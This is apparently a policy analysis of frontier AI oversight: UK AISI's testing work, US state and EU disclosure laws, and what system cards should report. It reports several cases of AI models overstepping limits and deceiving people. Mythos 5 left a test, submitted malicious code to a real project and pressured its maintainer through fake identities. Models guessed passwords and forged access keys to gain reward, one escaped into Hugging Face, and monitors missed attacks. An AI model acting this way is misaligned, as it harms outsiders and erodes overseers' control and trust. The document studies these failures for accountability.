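The paper's subtitle calls this kind of monitoring a "fragile opportunity", and later events support that. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an attack on a real system because the model's reasoning had explained the attack away. The partnership is therefore studying a real problem, but it has little to show publicly so far. The AI Security Institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 mentions no new joint paper with Google DeepMind, although the one-line summaries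 may omit some co-authors.

Work with other companies has produced more. In October 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a study of data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the material a model learns from. They concluded that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. A company is a useful partner for such a study because it has the equipment and experience to train models on altered data.

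Some companies have also let the institute test systems they do not sell. In July 2026, the institute described early lessons from trying to defeat the internal monitors that frontier developers use. Without such tests, outsiders would have to trust that these monitors work. The institute's partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI.

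The companies and institutes also share tools. UK AISI ran its simulations of Astra on a version of Petri, a free testing tool that Anthropic published in 2025. The institute had already modified Petri to make it more realistic for the case study of Opus 4.5. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared runs from the original and modified versions, it rated the modified version's as less like a test 74% of the time. The institute also gives away its own testing software, Inspect, which other governments' institutes and independent evaluators use, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note.

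The list of posts does not mention any dataset that a company and the institute released together.

### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The institute was running a hacking exercise on several models, including Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected customers in June. Mythos 5 had gone outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

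The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing, and worked with it to notify the affected users. The institute also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

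UK AISI acknowledged its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the companies' filters, which was common practice, but it had no system built to monitor the tests as they ran. As models improved, it was too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still an acceptable risk. Errors in some of its instructions also made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that, given this set-up, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising".

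AISI explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. By then it had tightened its control of internet access and added live monitoring.

Anthropic took longer to publish its analysis. On 9 September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covered four other cases, and said there that it planned to assess the British one separately. Unlike in most cases, the government had the evidence and the company needed it. Anthropic and the institute agreed that a few researchers at each could read the complete records, while a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. The institute also arranged to share the records with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, for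 a separate review.

Both sides published their analyses on 23 October and agree on the main facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. This fits the institute's total of ten runs, because both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run.

They describe the effects a little differently. In August the institute wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". In October AISI (2026) wrote, more strongly, that "no real-world harm was caused". Anthropic wrote that the actions had "impacted real people and organizations". All three statements can be true, because the attack failed but the model still wasted a maintainer's time and tried to deceive them. The August wording is the safest, because investigators can rarely be certain they have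 found every effect.

They also emphasize different things about the model's conduct. Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues write of "motivated reasoning", meaning the model found poor excuses to believe the maintainer was simulated.

They tested this by replaying the situation in a simulation. They added up to 16 corrections to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued in every run, even though, when asked directly, it often said that continuing would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit note not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

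The most important disagreement is about whether Anthropic has solved the problem. In the institute's wider set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that better training may have contributed to the drop. The institute is not willing to conclude this, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The later models' good behaviour in the exercises may therefore not carry over to real work.

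The institute lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the models, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, so it could not settle the question. Anthropic has that information, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer. METR's review could help if Anthropic shows METR the training records as well as the transcripts.

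## What must companies disclose by law?

Frontier AI developers have been required by law to make disclosures in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws require large developers to document how they manage the most severe risks, report on each new model and alert a government body after a serious incident. The American laws make most of this information public, while under the EU's AI Act most of it goes to a regulator, which can also demand to test the model.

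Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Lawmakers risked writing the wrong rules if they acted too early and leaving people unprotected if they acted too late, a dilemma that Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trust but Verify* for the Carnegie Endowment. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices for now and disclose evidence that later lawmakers can use.

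New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The three state laws now share most of their definitions word for word.

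| Law | Covers | Documents and recipients | Incident deadline | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Public: safety framework, and a report with each new model. Office of Emergency Services: summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
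| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, with a disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in California, but summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, with a yearly disclosure statement. Public: a yearly outside audit | 72 hours, to the agency and the Attorney General; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
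| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Developers that offer a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the EU; no revenue threshold | AI Office: notice of the model, safety framework and model report. Public: summary of the training data | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

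### Who has to comply

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. The states count any later retraining as well as the original training run, so a company can pass the threshold by heavily reworking an older model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million becomes a "large frontier developer" and takes on the full set of duties.

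A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report with each model, with details such as the model's release date and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the main fines in all three states apply only to large developers. A young company that trained a very large model on investors' money would have to report serious incidents from its first day, but the Attorney General could not seek these fines if it failed to do so.

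The EU's threshold is ten times lower and does not depend on revenue. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The EU rules therefore cover more companies, and more of each company's older models, than the state laws do.

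New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. Before a large developer develops or operates a frontier model in either state, it must file a statement there with its names, offices, contacts and principal owners. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. The statements don't cover the models' abilities, but they give each state a list of whom to ask. Both states will publish their lists.

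### A company's own framework becomes binding

Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks but faced no penalty for ignoring them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including their capability thresholds, their use of outside evaluators and the risks of using their own models internally. Each company decides what to write under each heading, but failing to follow its framework is itself a violation, with the same maximum fine as failing to publish one. New York has the same rule, and Illinois will from 2028.

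The weakness is that a company with a vague framework has less to violate. A company may also rewrite its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days, and the state has no power to reject the change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument for letting companies draft their own frameworks, but it doesn't address vague ones.

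In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI wrote the framework, so it stood to gain from the ambiguity. Only the Attorney General can take such an accusation to court.

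All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. The ban also covers statements outside the required documents, so an executive who exaggerated a model's safeguards in an interview could put the company in breach.

### Reports on new models and on internal use

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it deploys it. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. The law adds little work for companies that already publish thorough system cards, but they can no longer skip one or publish it weeks after launch.

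The California Legislature defined deployment as making a model available to any third party for use, so a limited release to a few chosen customers should trigger the report just as a public launch would. Giving a model to an institute for testing does not trigger it, which means the law gives companies no reason to deny evaluators access.

California and New York require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The 2023 pledges included no similar commitment. In California, the summaries are due every three months by default, but a company can set a different "reasonable" schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the state must agree to the change. The summaries are confidential, and companies may redact the public documents to protect trade secrets and security.

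Illinois goes further on verification and is the first state to require an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Because the auditor checks compliance with the company's own framework, a company with a weak framework could still pass.

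A federal standard could replace some of these state requirements. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole law, but WSGR Data Advisor explains that the standard would also have to match the state's requirements on risk assessment and audits. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal body. Outsiders can't tell whether any of CAISI's unpublished agreements creates such a conflict.

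### Which incidents a company must report

New York and Illinois give a company 72 hours, against California's 15 days. The definition of a "critical safety incident" matters more than the deadline, and it is the same in all three states. A company has to report only:

- someone gaining access to, altering or stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if this leads to death or injury;
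- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer in order to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

These categories are narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would probably not have to report the theft to California. Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project during the UK institute's July 2026 exercise would probably not meet the definition either, because nobody was injured and the model deceived the project's maintainer, not Anthropic.

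Another incident that month is harder to classify. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI had to report the incident if the escape involved deceiving OpenAI and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could contest either point.

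The public will learn little about individual incidents. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and California's first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is due in January 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Outsiders therefore do not know how many incidents companies reported during SB 53's first year.

### What signing the EU code changes

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to do four things: test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce its systemic risks; keep it secure; and record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A company reading only this article would not know what document to send or when.

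The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the details in its chapter on safety and security. A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and a model report for each new model. The report describes the model, its test results and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company may not redact the Office's copy unless national security law requires it to. A signatory has to publish only summaries, and only as far as they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

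The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which run from the day the company learns its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The five-day deadline applies to theft of the model's weights even if no one is hurt, a case California does not require companies to report.

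Signing the code is voluntary, and the Article 55 duties are the same for companies that don't sign. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies. A company that hasn't signed must satisfy the AI Office in some other way, which probably means more questions and less certainty about what will be enough. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It can fine a signatory only for breaching the Act, not for departing from the code alone, but a signatory that departs from the code loses its simplest way to show compliance.

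Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter covers the model report and the incident deadlines, so xAI has made the same commitments as the others on those points. Meta has not signed any part of the code.

### One model, from training to incident

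An imaginary company has $2 billion in annual revenue, offices in San Francisco and customers in Europe, and has signed the EU code. It finishes training a model on 1 March, having used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and its staff start using the model that day. It releases the model in both places on 1 June, and on 10 July it learns of a serious incident.

California does not require a company to file anything when training ends, but the company's framework must already be on its website. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Because the company plans its computing power in advance, it will normally give this notice before training ends. The AI Office should also have the company's current framework.

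From March to June, the model is used only inside the company. If the company assesses the catastrophic risk from this use, it must send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. On the default schedule, it could send the summary nearly three months after staff began using the model. No specific EU filing is due at this stage. Signatories of the code agree to assess risks throughout development, but the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. The Act's preamble is unclear about models that are not on the market. It exempts models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

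On 1 June the company publishes its Californian report, most likely as part of the system card, and gives the AI Office the model report. The code allows the company to deliver the full model report up to 15 working days late if it first sends an interim version and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The company can launch without approval or a reply from either government.

On 10 July the company discovers that an agent running on its model has broken into a French hospital's network, without anyone telling it to, and that a patient has died because doctors could not open her records. This is probably a loss of control causing death, so the company must report it to California by 25 July. SB 53 does not require the harm to occur in California. If other patients are still in danger, the company has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

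The EU deadlines are shorter. The company has until 12 July if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation, and until 15 July if it counts only as a serious cybersecurity breach. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

Now suppose the patient survives unharmed and the hospital spends €20 million on repairs. California would probably receive no report, because nobody was injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. The company would still have to send the AI Office a report within five days.

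### What the AI Office can demand

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not open formal investigations into developers or fine them until 2 August 2026. Enforcement against frontier developers began on schedule. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

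The AI Office can now request information and documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct problems or reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also commission independent evaluators, whose access can include source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). None of the three American state laws gives an agency the right to test a model.

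Refusing to cooperate can be expensive even if the company has done nothing else wrong. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of that size.

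The Commission was in a much weaker position with Anthropic earlier in 2026, before it had these powers. The Next Web reports that the Commission sought access to Claude Mythos for months before the company agreed in June to share the model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that it was asking about the model's systemic risks under the AI Act, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites Courthouse News. Tech Jack Solutions adds that Anthropic had not deployed the model at the time. Anthropic had signed the code, but the code requires a model report only when a model goes on the market, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for refusing.

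A company that failed to comply with a similar request today could face a fine, at least for a model already on sale in the EU. For an unreleased model, the company could still question whether the Office has the right to ask.

The Office is also small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that the Office has 145 staff, including 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, recommends concentrating these people on the few companies with the most capable models. Political pressure may matter as much as staffing. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

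### The first enforcement cases

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative before August and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

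OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about the break-in at Hugging Face and cases in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October and said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting. For years companies had decided for themselves how much to explain after an incident, but the Office had the power to require more.

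On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings against both companies that month, and the Commission said it was "currently assessing" their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision may slip to January and that neither company had commented publicly on the pending cases. Opening a case would not establish a breach, and as of early December the Commission had not publicly accused either company of one.

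The Commission may also lose on jurisdiction. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The companies could argue that a model under test is not on the EU market, so the duties in Article 55 did not yet apply. The Commission could answer that a developer which sells models in the EU has to manage their risks while it builds and tests them, and that the preamble makes no exception for models with systemic risk. If the companies won, the EU's strongest powers would apply only from release, and a company could keep its most capable model in-house without having to report on it to the AI Office.

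## What should a disclosure of capabilities and risks contain?

California's law and the EU code both require a company to report on each new model, but let it decide much of the detail. A useful disclosure gives a sceptical reader enough to work out what the model can do, what would stop someone from misusing it and how much risk remains.

A disclosure can be thorough even if the model it describes is dangerous. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, but did not test the models.

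Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and contains both strong and weak examples of disclosure. Both names refer to the same model, but Fable 5.1 is on general sale with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer and is open only to vetted users. A company that reports a model's faults in a document this long gives critics more to quote than one that publishes ten pages, so a long list of problems is poor evidence that the model is worse than its rivals.

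### How the company developed the model

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous collection of text. They then shape its behaviour in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success.

Anthropic's general description of this process is thin. It lists the kinds of data used (public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models) and says the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. It also mentions "rigorous post-training", a term that could cover almost any method. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of the previous model, Fable 5, as undisclosed.

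Much of this is a legitimate trade secret, and readers don't need most of it to judge whether the model is dangerous. Known faults in the training are more useful because they help readers predict the model's behaviour, and Anthropic reports these in detail. In some of its training tasks, the model operated a computer through the screen. A few of these tasks opened on a login page without supplying a password, and the model earned more reward if it guessed a common one such as "admin123". In more extreme cases, it created new access keys to get past the login.

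Anthropic then tested whether the habit carried over to new environments without this flaw. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the login details every time, as did all the other Claude models tested. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious tampering. The company found that around half of its computer-use environments rewarded cheating or made it possible, and removed them from future training until it could improve them.

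That will help later models, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained on the environments with loopholes. Customers can conclude that the model will probably try passwords nobody gave it, and should limit what it can access. Other developers can learn from the explanation of how Anthropic missed the fault. Anthropic had checked the environments with older models that weren't capable enough to find the loopholes, and it didn't recheck the environments after improving its methods.

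### What the model can do, and how hard testers tried

To interpret a test score, a reader needs to know which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, and how much time, computing power and help the model had.

In one of Anthropic's biology tests, Mythos 5.1 had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. It made eight attempts, with two hours, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The 57 human specialists who had done the same task had two to three hours. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the American labour market. It then gave the model reports on eight earlier attempts, 24 hours and twice as many tokens, and the model improved on every measure. A reader can conclude that the first result was well short of the model's limit and that a patient,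 well-funded user would get more out of it.

Test conditions can also exaggerate the danger. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a security flaw, in 245 of 250 attempts against version 147 of the Firefox browser. But the testers supplied known crashes as starting points and ran the browser's code without the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. The 98% success rate therefore doesn't measure the model's chance of taking over an ordinary user's computer.

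Companies should also report how hard they tried to bring out a model's full capabilities. In another hacking test, ExploitBench, Anthropic's software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and the model's average rose from 11.80 to 12.61 of 16 possible steps. This suggests that encouragement alone would not add much, although better tools might. For several biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and it acknowledged that even this version sometimes refused.

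A weak disclosure gives only a benchmark score or says only that testers "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability. Unless it also reports the hours spent testing, the tools used and the number of attempts, a reader cannot tell whether the result is reassuring or merely reflects a brief search.

### Which danger thresholds the model is near

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached it. A model reaches the upper one if it can substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the upper threshold because it made over-optimistic plans, seldom produced new ideas and sometimes misreported what scientific papers had found. Biology experts who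 tried to plan an attack with it gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4.

Anthropic also published a result that counts against its judgement. Five teams used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the two specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was small and defensive, so it does not overturn Anthropic's judgement. But it bears directly on whether the model can replace scarce expertise, and a biosecurity expert can use it to challenge the company's judgement.

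A bare statement that a model is "below the threshold" gives no such opening, and no warning of what is coming. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two cybersecurity tiers but added that it was getting closer to the upper one, which is information a government can use to plan.

Sometimes a company defines a threshold clearly but withholds the evidence on whether it has been crossed. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of AI research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The company reported that AI had not, but it redacted many of the internal measurements behind this conclusion from the public version of its August 2026 risk report, so the public has to take the claim on trust.

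### Safeguards, and the evidence that they work

Fable 5.1 screens requests about hacking in two stages. A detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. To judge whether this safeguard works as described, readers need to know how hard someone tried to defeat it.

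Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours on the task and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one by also using a less capable model, mostly by asking Fable 5.1 for harmless-looking pieces and having the other model assemble them. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. The company could test this by running the weaker model on its own and publishing the result.

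The strength of the attacker can change the result completely. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while it works, such as a web page or a file. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and later repeated the test with a stronger one.

| Share of attempts that succeeded, without extra detectors | Original attacker | Stronger attacker |
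|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Opus 5, with extended reasoning | 2.68% | 90.93% |

Opus 5 looked safer in the first test and much less safe in the second. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically powerful, but a customer who saw only the first results might have picked the wrong model. The company also traced every successful attack on Fable 5.1 to requests that a protection against hacking had passed to Opus 4.8, which exposed users to a different attack.

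A company should also report what share of its traffic each safeguard covers, because tests of how well a filter resists attack cannot show which traffic it runs on. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for the eleven months up to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious finding in the report.

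Disclosure can show that a safeguard was a bad idea. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a measure that would interfere with some AI development work without telling the user, and estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". The company withdrew the policy after widespread protest from researchers, few of whom would have noticed the measure without the disclosure.

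### Tests by outsiders

Readers need to know who a company's external testers were, what access they had and what they concluded, in the testers' own words. A company that writes only that it "worked with external experts" has disclosed almost none of this.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published several pages by METR, which tested the model's ability to do AI research. METR had access for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects that take several weeks. It said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR was thus a knowledgeable outsider that saw much of the company's evidence and found its view plausible.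 That is useful, but weaker than an independent measurement.

METR also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model, Mythos Preview, sped up their work. The staff reported a roughly fourfold gain on average. Anthropic published this criticism in its system card, which makes the rest of METR's section more credible.

Reviewers can help readers by listing the private evidence they saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists such evidence, including five redacted passages and some results of internal monitoring. The public cannot read this material but knows what the reviewer's opinion is based on.

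Disclosures can have gaps even when outsiders test a model. An unnamed partner of Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic reported this incident but gave no details of two other observations by partners, because it needed their permission. Readers know about the omission only because Anthropic asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft with internal discussions, and then published the model's comments. This unusual check cannot replace an independent one, but it did find a real omission.

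### What has changed since the last model

Customers and governments already have some experience with the previous model, so comparing the new model with it helps them see where to look for new problems. Disclosing what got worse is more valuable than disclosing what improved, which companies already have strong reason to advertise.

Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to each conversation, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5. The share of undesirable answers therefore rose from 2.9% to 5.3%. With the instructions from Anthropic's own app, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 both gave harmless responses about 99.5% of the time. The decline therefore matters more to a business that builds its own product on the model than to someone who uses the app.

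OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra show why readers should consider improvements and declines together. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra's monitorability had decreased, which means its misbehaviour is harder for a monitor to spot. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect weaker detection. OpenAI may have ruled this out, but a reader would want to see how.

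Changes in the tests can look like changes in the model. Mythos 5 beat Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on the updated version of a virology exam, but Opus 5 had beaten Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version. Anthropic published both sets of scores, so a reader can see that the ranking depends on the version. Companies should also disclose corrections to the document itself, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does by opening with a dated list of them.

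Comparing a new model with an older one is risky when it replaces a fresh assessment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, it raised its general estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the assessment of Fable 5 was too optimistic, the same error affected the assessment of every later model that Anthropic compared with it.

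### Residual risk, and who accepted it

Companies usually describe residual risk in words. In April 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic changed the label to "low" in August. These descriptions show that the risk was rising but not how large it was, and the label stayed at "very low" through at least one increase.

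Nobody can calculate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe with much precision, so a disclosure has to describe some of the risk in words. But parts of the risk are measurable, and a company should give figures for those parts and explain what the figures leave out.

A disclosure should also name the person or committee that accepted the remaining risk, report any serious objections, and describe what would lead the company to reconsider the decision. Anthropic writes "we assess" and "we judge" in its conclusions, so a reader can't tell whether "we" means the board or a product team working to a deadline.

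### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a filter meant to stop its model from helping with a dangerous task. Testers try 200 times to get past it and fail every time. The company could truthfully announce that the filter blocked 100% of attacks.

That does not show how often the filter might fail in use. If it fails in a proportion *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in 200 attempts is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.015, or 1.5%. A filter with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same figure.

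If people make a million similar attempts after release, up to about 15,000 could succeed. This is an upper bound, and the true number may be close to zero. But the test cannot rule out 15,000, and readers would not guess that from "100%". To lower the bound to 150 in a million, the company would need to test about 20,000 attempts with no successes.

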